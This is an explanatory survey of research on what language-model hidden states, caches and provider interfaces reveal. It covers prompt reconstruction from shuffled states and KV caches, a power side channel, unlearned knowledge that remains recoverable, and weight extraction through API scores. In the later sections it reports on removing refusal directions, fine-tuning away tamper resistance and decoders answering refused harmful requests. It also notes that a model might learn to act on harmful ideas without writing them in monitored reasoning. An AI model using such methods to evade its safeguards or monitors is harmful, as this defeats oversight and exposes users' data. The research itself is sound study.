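Cryptographic methods let several parties run a computation together without any of them seeing the input, but for language models they are thousands of times slower than ordinary inference. To save time, *PermLLM* (2024) and *CENTAUR* (2024) combined cryptography with shuffling, so that one party performs the steps that need the most computation on unencrypted hidden states whose numbers are in a random order. A list of 1,000 numbers has about 10²⁵⁶⁷ possible orders. *CENTAUR* pointed out that no existing work had compromised shuffled states of this kind.

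*Hidden No More* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) did so the following year. The attacker is one of the parties that run the model. It tries to learn the user's text from what it receives while following the agreed procedure, so nobody has reason to suspect it. It has every token's hidden state at one layer and, in the basic version of the attack, the weights of an open-weight model.

In *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* (2025), the same researchers tested 1,000 prompts of up to 50 tokens. From unshuffled states, they recovered every prompt exactly at each of six layers of Gemma 2 2B, and at least 99.7 per cent of prompts at each of six layers of Llama 3.1 8B. The few errors mostly involved unexpected line breaks, hyphens or accidentally repeated words. The search compared only about 100 candidates per token, because it started with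 those a language model ranked most likely, and it took around two minutes for a 50-token prompt. The method also worked in small-scale tests on prompts of more than 200 tokens.

Pal, Choi and colleagues explain in *Breaking Permutation Security in LLM Inference* why shuffling hidden states does not protect users' text, despite the huge number of possible orders. Shuffling a hidden state changes the order of its numbers but not their values. The lists (0.3, −0.5, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.3, −0.5) are identical when sorted, so an attacker can compare sorted lists without finding the original order. Shuffling the tokens also fails, because only one of the states can belong to the first token of the text. When a scheme shuffled both the numbers and the tokens, the share of perfectly recovered prompts fell slightly, and the researchers still recovered much of the text in the remaining cases.

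Adding noise was not a dependable defence either, since Thomas and colleagues report that their method remained effective against it. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that recovery tolerates some error, which may explain why. A small amount of noise leaves the correct token as the closest match, and enough noise to change the match also alters the values that the rest of the model uses.

### Splitting the text among machines

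Thomas and colleagues propose a defence, Cascade, that leaves gaps in what each machine receives. One machine might hold the hidden states of tokens 1, 2, 7 and 8, another those of tokens 3, 4, 9 and 10, and a third those of tokens 5 and 6. Additional machines compute the attention between these groups. To get from token 2 to token 7, the first machine would have to guess five tokens at once. With Gemma's vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, that means up to

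256,000⁵ ≈ 10²⁷ candidates

or more than 30 billion years at a billion candidates per second. Likely-word guesses would shorten this, so the gaps need a safety margin.

In *Cascade*, Thomas, Zahran and colleagues measured the resources needed to run BERT-Large, an older and much smaller language model, on a 128-token input. Puma and MPCFormer are cryptographic methods.

| Method | Time | Data exchanged |
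|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inference | 0.27 seconds | none between parties |
| Cascade on 18 machines | 1.58 seconds | 0.2 GB |
| Puma | 74 seconds | 27 GB |
| MPCFormer | 141 seconds | 33 GB |

Cascade therefore takes about six times as long as ordinary inference and needs many more machines. The cryptographic methods are far slower and impractical for chat models. One of them, Puma, needs around 55 minutes to process a 128-token prompt once with Llama 2 7B.

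Cascade is fast, but it has no proof of security. Every machine receives some of the text in readable form, because the starting vectors of its tokens identify them. A decoder trained to fill the gaps from the hidden states after the first layer reached an overlap score of 0.70 out of 1 in the weakest arrangement, where tokens went singly to four groups of machines. The score fell to 0.22 when runs of eight tokens went to eight groups. Cascade also depends on the machines not sharing what they receive. A company that operates all of them can combine the pieces, so a user needs several independent hosts.

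### Long prompts and deep layers

Dong and colleagues tested whether hidden states from deep layers, where a model has processed the text for longer, are harder to turn back into the user's words. They used six models with up to 70 billion parameters, and the texts were medical consultations and requests for help with programming. The attacker is either a server that runs some of the model's layers or an outside safety auditor who has permission to see hidden states and secretly keeps them.

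When the attacker has the weights, the method adjusts a made-up input as a whole, rather than testing tokens one by one, until its hidden states resemble the observed ones. It then replaces each adjusted vector with the nearest real token. From the middle layer of Llama 3 8B, the researchers reconstructed a medical prompt of 4,112 tokens, roughly the length of a short article. The reconstruction scored 86.9 out of 100 for token matching and 95.2 for similarity of meaning. It was less exact than those of Thomas and colleagues, and in a medical record the wrong tokens could include a dose or a name.

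Token-by-token searches can find the exact input by testing the vocabulary, at least for short prompts. Dong and colleagues, who published the same year, thought this almost impossible because current models have so many layers and such large vocabularies. In the worst case, the number of candidates grows only in proportion to the length of the text, so a longer prompt takes an attacker more time to recover but does not make recovery infeasible.

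An auditor of a closed model may see hidden states without having the weights. Dong and colleagues' method first checks whether the model derives from a public one, since the public weights may then be close enough to use. If it doesn't, the attacker runs their own texts through the target, collects the hidden states and trains a second model to translate them back into text. For prompts of about 1,000 tokens, this reached a token-matching score of 81.6. It works less well if the training texts differ in kind from what users write.

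The researchers tried four defences: rounding the numbers, randomly dropping some of them, adding noise to the input vectors, and adding noise according to differential privacy, a mathematical standard that limits how much a result can reveal about any one input. None stopped the method for attackers without the model's weights unless the defence also made the model much less useful. A defence that changes the states for everybody, as noise does, has this problem because the rest of the model must compute its reply from the same damaged numbers.

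### The KV cache and protected hardware

Some cloud companies offer to run models inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the hardware that even the company operating the machine is not supposed to be able to read. Customers who pay for this expect the host not to have their text, so the KV cache is valuable to a curious host. Luo and colleagues explain that services that need to give many users quick answers deliberately move the cache out of the protected area because it is too large to keep there. The host then has the cache without breaking into anything. It also has the weights if it owns the model, or can often get them if the model is open-weight.

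Luo and colleagues reconstructed users' input from the cache in three ways. The most direct is algebra. If x is the vector that enters the first layer for one token and W is the weight matrix that turns it into a value v, then

v = xW, so x = vW⁻¹

provided that W has an inverse, and x identifies the token. This worked on older models such as the first Llama. Newer ones compute keys and values that are shorter than x, which saves memory and also rules out the calculation, much as one cannot recover two numbers from their sum. In deeper layers, x is a hidden state that already mixes information from several tokens, so the algebra would not lead straight to a word.

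Searching token by token avoids both problems. The attacker computes the cache entry for each candidate token and looks for one unusually close to the stored entry. This requires no inverse and works at any layer. The third method takes the least effort. The attacker loads the stolen cache into a copy of the model and adds an instruction to repeat the preceding text. The model then decodes the cache itself, although it may summarise the text instead of reproducing it.

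An ordinary customer cannot read the cache but might infer some of its contents from the service's behaviour. If two prompts begin in the same way, some services reuse the cached part and serve the second request sooner. PromptPeek, a method discussed by Luo and colleagues and by Fu and colleagues, uses this difference to work out other customers' prompts. Luo and colleagues consider it impractical against current systems, which reuse the cache only in blocks, typically of 16 tokens. An attacker would have to guess a whole block at once, and with 100,000 possible tokens there are 10⁸⁰ possible blocks. This count overstates the difficulty when most of a block is standard wording, because some strings of tokens are more likely than others.

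Luo and colleagues developed KV-Cloak to protect the cache itself. It multiplies the keys and values by secret matrices and puts the entries of each block into a new random order. The model can undo both steps, so its accuracy stays practically the same. The multiplication changes the numbers, which an attacker could otherwise sort and compare. The new order for each block makes it harder to work out the secret from many observations. The operator does much of the extra computation in advance by building some of the secret matrices into the model's weights, and the remaining delay is mostly below 1 per cent.

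In the researchers' tests, KV-Cloak reduced all three kinds of reconstruction to random noise. This makes it much more practical than differential privacy, which harmed accuracy, or full encryption, which was too slow. But the shuffling-based schemes also withstood every known attack until somebody designed one for them, so other groups need to test KV-Cloak. The secret matrices must also stay inside the protected hardware, because a host that could read them could reverse the disguise as easily as the model does.

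### What a recurrent state retains

A KV cache has a separate entry for every token, whereas a recurrent state mixes all of them. In Gated DeltaNet, the version that Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models use, each new token changes the state S as follows:

S′ = α(I − βkkᵀ)S + βkvᵀ

S is a table of 128 by 128 numbers, k and v are a key and a value computed from the new token, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves S unchanged when multiplied by it. The factor α, between 0 and 1, makes older content fade. The term with kkᵀ removes some of what the table stored under a similar key, and the last term writes in the new value. β controls how strongly the new token overwrites the old content. No entry in the table belongs to a single word, so a service cannot delete one sentence from it.

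Fu and colleagues tested how much someone could learn from a small, imprecise view of such states. They wrote histories for invented people, each with a private condition, a secret "vault word" and three rules for how the assistant should respond. They took 8,192 of the 4.7 million numbers in the recurrent state of Qwen3.5-2B, or 0.17 per cent, and replaced each with the count of ones in its eight-bit binary code, a value from 0 to 8. They trained simple classifiers on data from 384 of the invented people and tested them on 128 others, with four possible answers for each item.

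| What the classifier predicted | Correct, in two runs | By guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Private condition | 84% and 89% | 25% |
| Vault word | 43% and 34% | 25% |
| Response rules, depending on the rule | 35–50% | 25% |
| Condition and vault word together | 37% and 30% | 6% |

The classifiers pick from short lists and have not recovered sentences, and several of their scores are only moderately above chance. The attacker must also know in advance what to look for and have labelled examples from the same model. Still, the classifiers use only tiny fractions of the state. On IBM's Granite, another model with a recurrent state, 32 well-chosen numbers were enough to identify the condition 75 per cent of the time.

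Adding noise to the counts only partly helped. With 8,192 numbers from Granite, noise with a standard deviation of 1 lowered accuracy on the condition from between 69 and 83 per cent to about 50 per cent. A standard deviation of 2 lowered it to about 40 per cent, still above the 25 per cent expected from guessing, and lowered accuracy on the response rule from 100 to about 70 per cent.

The states also made it possible to infer facts that nobody had stated explicitly. For 300 synthetic authors of online comments, a classifier using 0.17 per cent of the Qwen state estimated age with an average error of 6.6 years, compared with 11.3 years for always guessing the median. It also beat the simplest guess on sex, relationship status and education.

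To test how long the information lasts, Fu and colleagues continued the conversations on public subjects and applied the original classifiers without retraining them. After 24 further turns, accuracy on the condition had fallen to 42 per cent, compared with 21 per cent for matched conversations in which a different condition had replaced the original one. For the response rule, the figures were 45 and 26 per cent. The conversations were under 1,000 tokens long, so the experiment does not show what survives weeks of use. The old content also still affected the model's computation. When the researchers replaced one conversation's recurrent state with another's, the model's preference between two answers shifted towards the other conversation's rule in all 384 pairs.

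### A leak through power readings

An outsider may be able to learn about users without reading the hidden states. Nvidia's A100, a data-centre processor, can be divided among several customers, each with separate memory, but software can read the power consumption of the whole chip. Fu and colleagues used these readings to estimate the ages of people whose conversations the chip processed.

The researchers exploited a design called mixture of experts, in which a model sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks. The recurrent state influences which subnetworks the model uses, even when the new text is public and the same for everyone. In the experiment, a chip processed a private session in a batch with copies of a known public one. The more the two sessions differed in the subnetworks they used, the more work the batch required and the later the chip's power consumption dropped. The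 researchers timed the drop, repeated the measurement with four different public sessions and estimated age from the results.

In the more realistic version, an attacker with an unprivileged account submitted public text to stored sessions and watched the power reading, without seeing the private text or any reply. For 60 synthetic authors, the average error was 9.6 years, compared with 11.3 for always guessing the median, an improvement too small for an attacker to learn much about any one person. When the researchers isolated the recurrent state's contribution by taking everything else from public text, the error was 7.8 years.

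The attack required a service that let the attacker's account add text to other people's stored sessions, which a real provider should not allow. It also required many repeated requests and a calibration in the same session for each person. In a separate experiment with physical access, the researchers ran one step of the computation on a programmable chip on a laboratory bench. They identified the private condition of 47 to 51 out of 64 people from the chip's power consumption, although every run followed exactly the same schedule. Making the hardware's timing independent of the data is therefore not enough to prevent this leak.

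The easiest protection is to stop customers from reading the power consumption of a chip they share. Nvidia had already recommended switching off such telemetry on divided processors and in confidential computing, after earlier researchers used it to identify which models were running. Customers then lose a measurement they may use to monitor their own jobs. For the state itself, Fu and colleagues advise applying the same access rules as for the prompt that produced it, and clearing or recomputing it between sessions. If the state is cleared, the model either loses the earlier conversation or has to process its text again, which storing the state had avoided. Recomputing also lets users delete a passage, because the service can leave it out.

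### Hidden states in safety logs

A safety auditor who records hidden states may collect what an attacker needs, which is the states of every token from a known layer of a known model. Anyone who copies the log and has the model's weights can search for the text that produced them. If the model is closed, an auditor with permission to run test prompts can still train the translating model that Dong and colleagues describe. Removing users' messages from an audit file therefore doesn't make it anonymous if the hidden states remain.

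Nikolaou and colleagues conclude from this that hidden states computed from a user's message should carry the same legal obligations as the message. The data protection commissioner in Hamburg has argued that a model's weights are not personal data, because training turns the texts into abstract mathematical representations. The researchers reply that this reasoning concerns training data and does not extend to hidden states. The legal conclusion is their view, not a court's, but the technical part of their argument is strong wherever someone could plausibly obtain both the states and the weights.

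Storing fewer numbers reduces the risk but does not remove it. PRISM recovers most of an agent's instructions from the end of a reply alone, where a token-by-token search could not start. Fu and colleagues' classifiers worked with less than 0.2% of a state. Auditors should test a partial record with a trained decoder before treating it as less sensitive than the text.

None of these researchers reports anyone stealing hidden states or caches from a real service and reading users' text from them. Fu and colleagues experimented only on their own workloads, with synthetic people. Thieves have had easier ways to get users' text. Fu and colleagues mention that in 2026 one misconfigured database exposed, in plain text, hundreds of millions of chat messages from tens of millions of users.

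A company can avoid keeping such a log by decoding hidden states immediately and discarding them, as suggested for PRISM. The auditor then cannot return to the old states with a new question. But the text and the weights determine the hidden states, apart from small differences between machines, so a company that stores the text and weights securely can recompute the states when someone needs them. This takes computing time and requires keeping the old version of the model, but the company then has one sensitive record to protect instead of two.

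## Knowledge that a model refuses to give or was trained to forget

Facts learned in training stay in a model's weights, unlike the text a user enters. Some of these facts could help someone make a weapon, and others are private. When a model with a safeguard fails to answer a dangerous question, an auditor needs to know whether the safeguard removed the knowledge or only stopped the model from stating it. This matters most for open-weight models, because a developer can't recall copies that people have downloaded.

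### Refusal, unlearning and filtering

Refusal training teaches an already trained model to decline harmful requests. It changes which requests the model answers but generally does not remove the model's knowledge.

Unlearning is further training meant to remove the knowledge itself. The developer collects a forget set, which contains the unwanted material, and a retain set of material that the model should still handle well. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, write the usual aim as

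minimise L_f + αL_r

where L_f is high when the model still produces answers from the forget set, L_r is high when it does badly on the retain set, and α sets the balance. Most methods compute L_f from the model's output, so training can succeed by changing only what the model writes. One exception, RMU, pushes the hidden states for the forget set away from their usual values. A related technique, model editing, changes selected weights to alter a single fact.

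Data filtering acts before training. The developer removes documents on the dangerous subject, so that the model never learns from them.

### Facts that survived deletion

In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) used hidden states in an early test of deletion. They took facts that GPT-J, an older open-weight model, knew and could state in a single token, such as "Spain". They edited the model to give a meaningless reply instead of each answer, then looked for the answer in the middle layers with variants of the logit lens. For comparison, they also asked the edited model rephrased questions, which requires only black-box access.

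Each method could propose up to 20 answers and succeeded if the right one was among them. This rule is generous, but a thief may be able to try 20 passwords, and someone who asked for a phone number to be deleted is unlikely to accept its appearing in a list of ten. The table shows the results for two editing techniques, ROME and MEMIT, on two collections of facts. The defence extends the editing to the middle layers, where it trains the model to spread probability evenly over the vocabulary.

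| Technique and facts | Hidden states | Rephrasing | Hidden states, with defence | Rephrasing, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, CounterFact | 38% | 29% | 2.4% | 28% |
| ROME, zsRE | 59% | 13% | 2.9% | 19% |
| MEMIT, CounterFact | 73% | 49% | 39% | 51% |
| MEMIT, zsRE | 89% | 29% | 40% | 30% |

Without the defence, reading hidden states recovered more facts than rephrasing the questions in every case. The defence worked well against hidden-state reading when combined with ROME, but it did nothing to stop rephrasing. With the defence in place, rephrasing recovered more than reading in three of the four cases. An auditor who tested only the hidden states of the model in the first row would have concluded that the facts were almost gone.

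Some of the successes may be good guesses, because a model that never learned where somebody was born can still place likely countries among 20 candidates. The main results don't include such a model for comparison.

### A number that the output ignores

A fact can remain in a hidden state without affecting what the model writes. Suppose the hidden state in the invented logit-lens example had a third number, x, and the vectors for the model's three words, "gold", "the" and "tree", each had a 1 in the third place. The scores would then be 3.5 + x, 2 + x and 1 + x. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the probabilities would stay at 0.77, 0.17 and 0.06 whatever x is. The number x could therefore encode a forgotten fact that nobody could detect from the output.

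Reisizadeh and colleagues turn this into a theorem about mutual information, I(A;B), which measures how much knowing B reduces uncertainty about A. S is the sensitive fact, R the last hidden state, Z the next token and C the text so far:

I(S;R) ≥ ½ log(1 + N/τ²)
I(S;Z|C) ≤ ε² · Var(μ)

Here μ is the average position of the hidden state along one direction for a given fact. Var(μ) and N both measure how widely that position varies between facts, τ² is the amount of noise along the direction, and ε is how strongly the output responds to the direction. If ε is zero, the output reveals nothing about the fact through this direction, but the first bound does not change. Assuming normally distributed noise, the theorem proves that a model can suppress a fact without erasing it, but it cannot show that unlearning has this effect in practice.

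The researchers applied several unlearning methods to models with 1 to 7 billion parameters to make them forget material about invented authors, BBC news and hazardous biology. At each layer, they trained a copy of the model's output table to produce the answers from the hidden states, using 80 per cent of the questions for training and the rest for testing. One news question was about the year in which Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. After unlearning with a common method, the model answered 2004, but the trained table recovered the correct year, 2005, from a late layer.

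Almost every method left more recoverable information about the invented authors in the hidden states than in the output. On hazardous biology, three methods brought the output score close to zero, but the hidden states still yielded substantial content. RMU had looked better than two of these methods on a multiple-choice test, with 31 per cent correct compared with about 42, and had also done well against linear probes. When the researchers used the trained table to generate free text, RMU leaked more than those two methods. A small disturbance in the ranking of four answers is enough to make a model choose the wrong option, so a low multiple-choice score is weak evidence that it has forgotten anything.

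Research on other models also suggests that unlearning can leave information in the hidden states. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) examines classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, and finds that unlearning mainly changed the weights of the final layer, while the layers below it still represented the forgotten categories. *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the amount of information about 20 forgotten subjects remaining in the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B clearly depended on the unlearning method.

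### Comparing with a model that never knew

Recovering an answer from hidden states does not prove that the model retained it. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), a study of image classifiers, includes the necessary control, a model retrained from scratch without the unwanted data. After one unlearning method, a linear probe could still identify the forgotten category 46 per cent of the time, but it did about as well on the retrained model, which had never seen that category in training. Evidently, what a model learns from other categories, such as cats and horses, can help a probe recognise dogs.

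The main experiments by Reisizadeh and colleagues do not include such a model. Their tables were also trained on most of the forget set, which contained 400 questions about only 20 invented authors. Unless the researchers kept the questions about each author together when they split the set, the tables could have learned in training about the authors they were tested on. The leftover knowledge is probably real, because it returns quickly after a little retraining, but the size of the leak is uncertain.

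An unsuccessful reading does not prove deletion either. Bazzani and Mossing give three reasons why information may be missing from a natural language autoencoder's descriptions: it may be absent from the hidden states, it may be there but contribute too little to the reconstruction for training to reward mentioning it, or the decoder may not yet have learned to report it. Bersia and Gaintseva found that an activation oracle can also develop a blind spot for the word that its target model conceals.

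PARS, a method proposed by Reisizadeh and colleagues, trains a model to unlearn while repeatedly retraining the tables used to read it. After brief retraining on part of the news forget set, a PARS model scored 26.8 for repeating the articles word for word, while models unlearned by other methods scored between 39.5 and 78.9. The original model had scored 56.3. The gain is useful but smaller than the researchers claim. They say PARS achieves perfect forgetting on the invented authors, but their results table lists a score of 13.0, compared with 26.7 before unlearning and 15.6 for the next-best method.

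### Refusal in the hidden states

Refusal training isn't meant to delete knowledge, so hidden states are useful here mainly for studying how refusal works. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that refusal in several open chat models depended largely on one direction in their hidden states. Without it, the models refused far fewer harmful requests, and strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones.

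*Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, summarises two revisions to this account from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found that refusal spans several dimensions and that many directions can each control it. Zhao and colleagues, in work unrelated to the cross-model decoder, found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. A model tricked into answering may therefore still represent the request as harmful, and a developer's monitoring system could try to detect this.

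*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 sets of refusals, some on safety grounds and others because a request was unclear or beyond the model's abilities. Each set had a distinct direction in the model's hidden states, but the directions had a common core. Steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

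These findings mean that refusal in an open-weight model can depend on a fairly small part of the computation, which someone with the weights can alter. The change leaves the dangerous knowledge in the model, and that person does not need to decode it from the hidden states.

### Decoders that answer refused questions

Two experiments used decoders to get content that a model refused to give. In the LatentQA experiment on harmful capabilities, the researchers used their decoder to alter the target model rather than read it, and the altered model complied with harmful requests that had failed with ordinary prompting. In 2026, *Can Activation Oracles Bypass Safety Training?* reported that an activation oracle, given hidden states from an open model with 8 billion parameters, answered a sizeable minority of harmful requests that the model almost always refused.

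The true share in the second experiment is probably lower than reported, because the model that graded the answers sometimes gave full marks to vague or irrelevant ones. The answers may also have come from the oracle rather than the target. The oracle began as a copy of the target, so it has the same knowledge from training, and it could have reconstructed the request from the hidden states and composed the answer itself. Li and colleagues showed that decoders do rely on their own knowledge, and that standard tests often don't detect this.

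Two observations count against the simplest version of this explanation. The oracle complied much less often when it received the same requests as ordinary text. It also produced some answers when given the hidden states of the target's refusals but not those of the request. But attention carries information about a request into the states of the reply, so the oracle could still have reconstructed the request. Hidden states are also an unusual form of input, so the oracle's refusal training may not work as well on them. The author acknowledges that the experiment cannot separate this effect from a genuine reading of the target.

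Someone who wants the answer doesn't care which model composed it, but an auditor can learn about the target's reasoning from the reading only if the answer was in the target's hidden states. If the oracle composed the answer, the experiment shows that the weights contain the knowledge, which refusal training was never meant to remove.

### Other routes for someone with the weights

Anyone who can run an activation oracle on an open-weight model already has the weights, so they can also prefill the model's replies, disable its refusals or fine-tune it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier attempts to make models resist tampering and reports that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, could consistently undo them. A decoder therefore adds little or no danger when knowledge is protected by refusal training.

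Knowledge that a model was trained to forget can sometimes be recovered without tampering with the model. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested six unlearning methods on three models in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*. By changing only the wording of the prompts, they recovered on average 51 per cent of the forgotten answers about news and 31 per cent of those about the Harry Potter books. They used the model's behaviour before unlearning to choose the wording, so an outsider without the original model would probably recover fewer answers.

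Asking the same question repeatedly also recovers much of what a model was trained to forget. Reisizadeh and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each question about the news material and measured how much leaked. The original model scored 96.4, and the unlearned models still scored between 80.6 and 93.2. Someone trying to extract the information would have to recognise the right answer among the 64, but often could, for instance by trying each one.

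Training a decoder to read forgotten knowledge requires more preparation. The trained output tables needed hundreds of questions and answers on the subject, and someone who has those could use them to fine-tune the model directly. Patil and colleagues' version of the logit lens needs no such training, and it recovered 9 to 59 percentage points more than rephrasing did when the developer had not protected the middle layers. This is the clearest extra gain for an extractor in these experiments, but it concerns harmless facts with one-word answers in an old model, and a method for producing a toxin takes more than one word to describe.

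A better reason for auditors to read hidden states is that the logit lens leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it cannot teach the model anything. If a model answers correctly after fine-tuning, the extra training may have restored the old knowledge or taught it again. Zhang and colleagues also object that fine-tuning in effect produces a new model, so an auditor learns less about the original. An auditor of an open-weight model should still try fine-tuning, because people who want to misuse the model will.

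None of these studies reports anyone using a decoder outside a research project to obtain knowledge that a model withheld.

### Leaving the documents out

Filtering dangerous information out of the training data leaves much less in the model for anyone to read or restore. Patil and colleagues considered this difficult and expensive, and preferred to delete facts from the weights. Two years later, O'Brien and colleagues showed that filtering could be inexpensive for at least one subject.

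The researchers wanted to remove biological knowledge related to weapons, so they used a language model to compile a list of specialist terms from about 24,000 papers. They kept all documents containing fewer than two of the terms, which made up about 92 per cent of the main training data. A small classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, selected which of the remaining documents to exclude. The whole process used less than 1 per cent of the computation needed to train the model. In a stricter version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document containing two or more of the terms.

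They then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered data and one on all of it. On WMDP-Bio, the usual test for this kind of knowledge, a model can score 46 per cent by always choosing the longest of the four answers. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also created a version that never shows the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models scored at about chance. The filtered models showed no measurable loss on general knowledge or common sense.

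To test how long the models would stay ignorant, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on the missing subject for 10,000 steps, using about 300 million tokens. The filtered models remained substantially resistant and withstood more than ten times as much training as models with safeguards added afterwards. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's hidden states when it processes harmful material. It quickly lost its effect even when the model was fine-tuned on ordinary Wikipedia text, which did not affect the filtered models' resistance.

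Ten thousand steps are a fairly small obstacle, since each run took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, which would cost roughly $100 at $3 per chip-hour. The researchers expect the shortage of suitable text to be a greater barrier. Making the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and dangerous material would be harder to assemble than these fairly harmless substitutes.

Filtering does not stop a model from using information in its prompt. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract. An agent with web search could find such text itself, although a person with the same search tool could read it without the model. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the supplied text, so it complements filtering. But every combination of safeguards failed when the researchers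 both fine-tuned a model and gave it the abstract.

This weakness can be useful when a provider controls the model. The provider of a closed model could train it without the dangerous material and connect it to a restricted database only for trusted users, such as vaccine researchers. But anyone can supply the missing documents to an open-weight model.

Filtering also appears to work for precise facts but not for general tendencies. Other groups removed toxic text from training data, and some of the resulting models were easier to provoke into harmful replies. Developers have to decide what to filter before training, so if a person later asks them to delete private information, they can't use filtering without training the model again. The experiments cover only one subject and use models that perform well below the best of their size, and they don't show how much useful biology a stronger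 model would lose.

O'Brien and colleagues did not search the filtered models' hidden states for the missing knowledge, and they leave the question of what ignorance looks like inside a model to future work. They publicly released both the filtered and unfiltered models, which gives other researchers the control that many unlearning tests lack. Researchers could also use these models to test whether a decoder's answers come from the hidden states it reads or from its own knowledge. If a decoder built on the unfiltered model gave correct answers from a filtered model's hidden states, with no relevant text in the prompt, the knowledge would almost certainly have come from the decoder.

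## What a provider's interface gives away about a closed model

Outsiders cannot run an activation decoder on a closed model, but its provider's interface may still return numbers computed from its hidden states, such as the probabilities of possible next words. Researchers used these numbers to recover part of the weights of two OpenAI models. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also sent customers their models' private reasoning in encrypted form, and researchers read it without breaking the encryption.

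### Recovering weights from word scores

A model's token scores are W·h, where W is its table of token vectors and h is the final hidden state. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens computes 100,000 scores from a hidden state of only a few thousand numbers. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used this difference in size to work backwards from the scores to W in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024).

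The invented logit-lens example, with three words and a hidden state of two numbers, is small enough to follow by hand. Suppose an outsider collects the scores from three replies:

| Reply | Hidden state (invisible to the outsider) | gold | the | tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (2, 1) | 3.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Second | (0, 2) | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Third | (2, 3) | 4.5 | 2 | 3 |

Every score in the third row is the sum of the two above it, because the third hidden state is the sum of the first two. Any further row would also be a combination of the first two, since multiples of (2, 1) and (0, 2) can add up to any pair of numbers. The outsider can therefore tell that the hidden state has two numbers without seeing it.

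If a hidden state has d numbers, the score lists from any number of replies span at most d dimensions. An outsider can collect lists until each new one is a combination of the old ones, and the number of independent lists is d. When Carlini and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 Small, whose hidden states have 768 numbers, they got 757 because the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

The first two rows also give the outsider a substitute for W. Read down the columns, they assign "gold" the vector (3.5, 1), "the" (2, 0) and "tree" (1, 2). The true vectors are (1.5, 0.5), (1, 0) and (0, 1). In both versions, the vector for "gold" is 1.5 times the vector for "the" plus 0.5 times the vector for "tree", so the outsider has the correct relations between the words but the wrong coordinates. In symbols, the outsider obtains

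W̃ = W·G

where G is an unknown table of d by d numbers. More replies would not help to find G, because

W·h = (W·G)·(G⁻¹·h)

and a model with the altered table and correspondingly altered hidden states would give exactly the same scores.

An outsider with complete score lists therefore also obtains the final hidden state of each reply, in the altered form G⁻¹·h. A linear probe would work on this form too, since it can learn weights that account for the change of coordinates. But this access is limited to the last layer, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their method to earlier ones.

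OpenAI's interface showed only the five highest probabilities, but it let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, for instance to keep a word out of the replies. The researchers could work out the scores of all the tokens by repeating requests with different adjustments. With OpenAI's permission, they tested this method on five of its models.

| OpenAI model | Numbers in a hidden state | Cost of finding this | Cost of recovering W |
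|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed all five hidden sizes and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. In the same month, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) described much the same method in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* and estimated the hidden size of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical harm in the extraction of a single layer, but OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to block the method or make it more expensive.

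Finlayson and colleagues were more interested in what customers could do with the scores. The set of score lists that a model can produce differs between models and changes when a model's weights change, so it can serve as a fingerprint. In tests on open models, the researchers could tell with high accuracy which model had produced a given list. A customer could use this to check that a provider is serving the model it advertises, or to notice an unannounced update, which is why the researchers prefer to call the leak a feature rather than a bug.

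### Why providers send out reasoning that customers cannot read

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. This chain of thought is ordinary text, so reading it does not require decoding activations. But it raises a similar conflict, because developers use it to monitor their models for safety and also hide it from customers.

Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) explain in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* why providers hide their models' reasoning. A competitor could train its own model on the reasoning, which may also contain private data or dangerous details that the answer leaves out. Such details remain partly because developers monitor the reasoning. If a developer trained a model to keep harmful ideas out of its reasoning, the model might learn to act on them without writing them down, and the monitors would lose their evidence. Developers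 therefore have reason to restrict a model's answers more than its reasoning.

A model often needs its earlier reasoning to continue a conversation. In *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) explains that providers do not always store conversations, and some customers use a mode in which the provider retains no data. So the provider sends the customer the reasoning as an encrypted block. The customer's software returns the block with the next message, and the provider decrypts it for the model. Customers cannot read the block, and the provider would notice if they changed it.

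### Blocks that worked anywhere

Green found in May 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic accepted blocks from other conversations and from other customers' accounts. He concluded that each company was probably using one key for all customers. In one test, a model reasoned about a social security number, and the number then appeared in a new session on a different account. Green could not reliably get models to disclose such contents. OpenAI told him it could not reproduce what he reported, and Anthropic told him it saw no security implications in replayed blocks.

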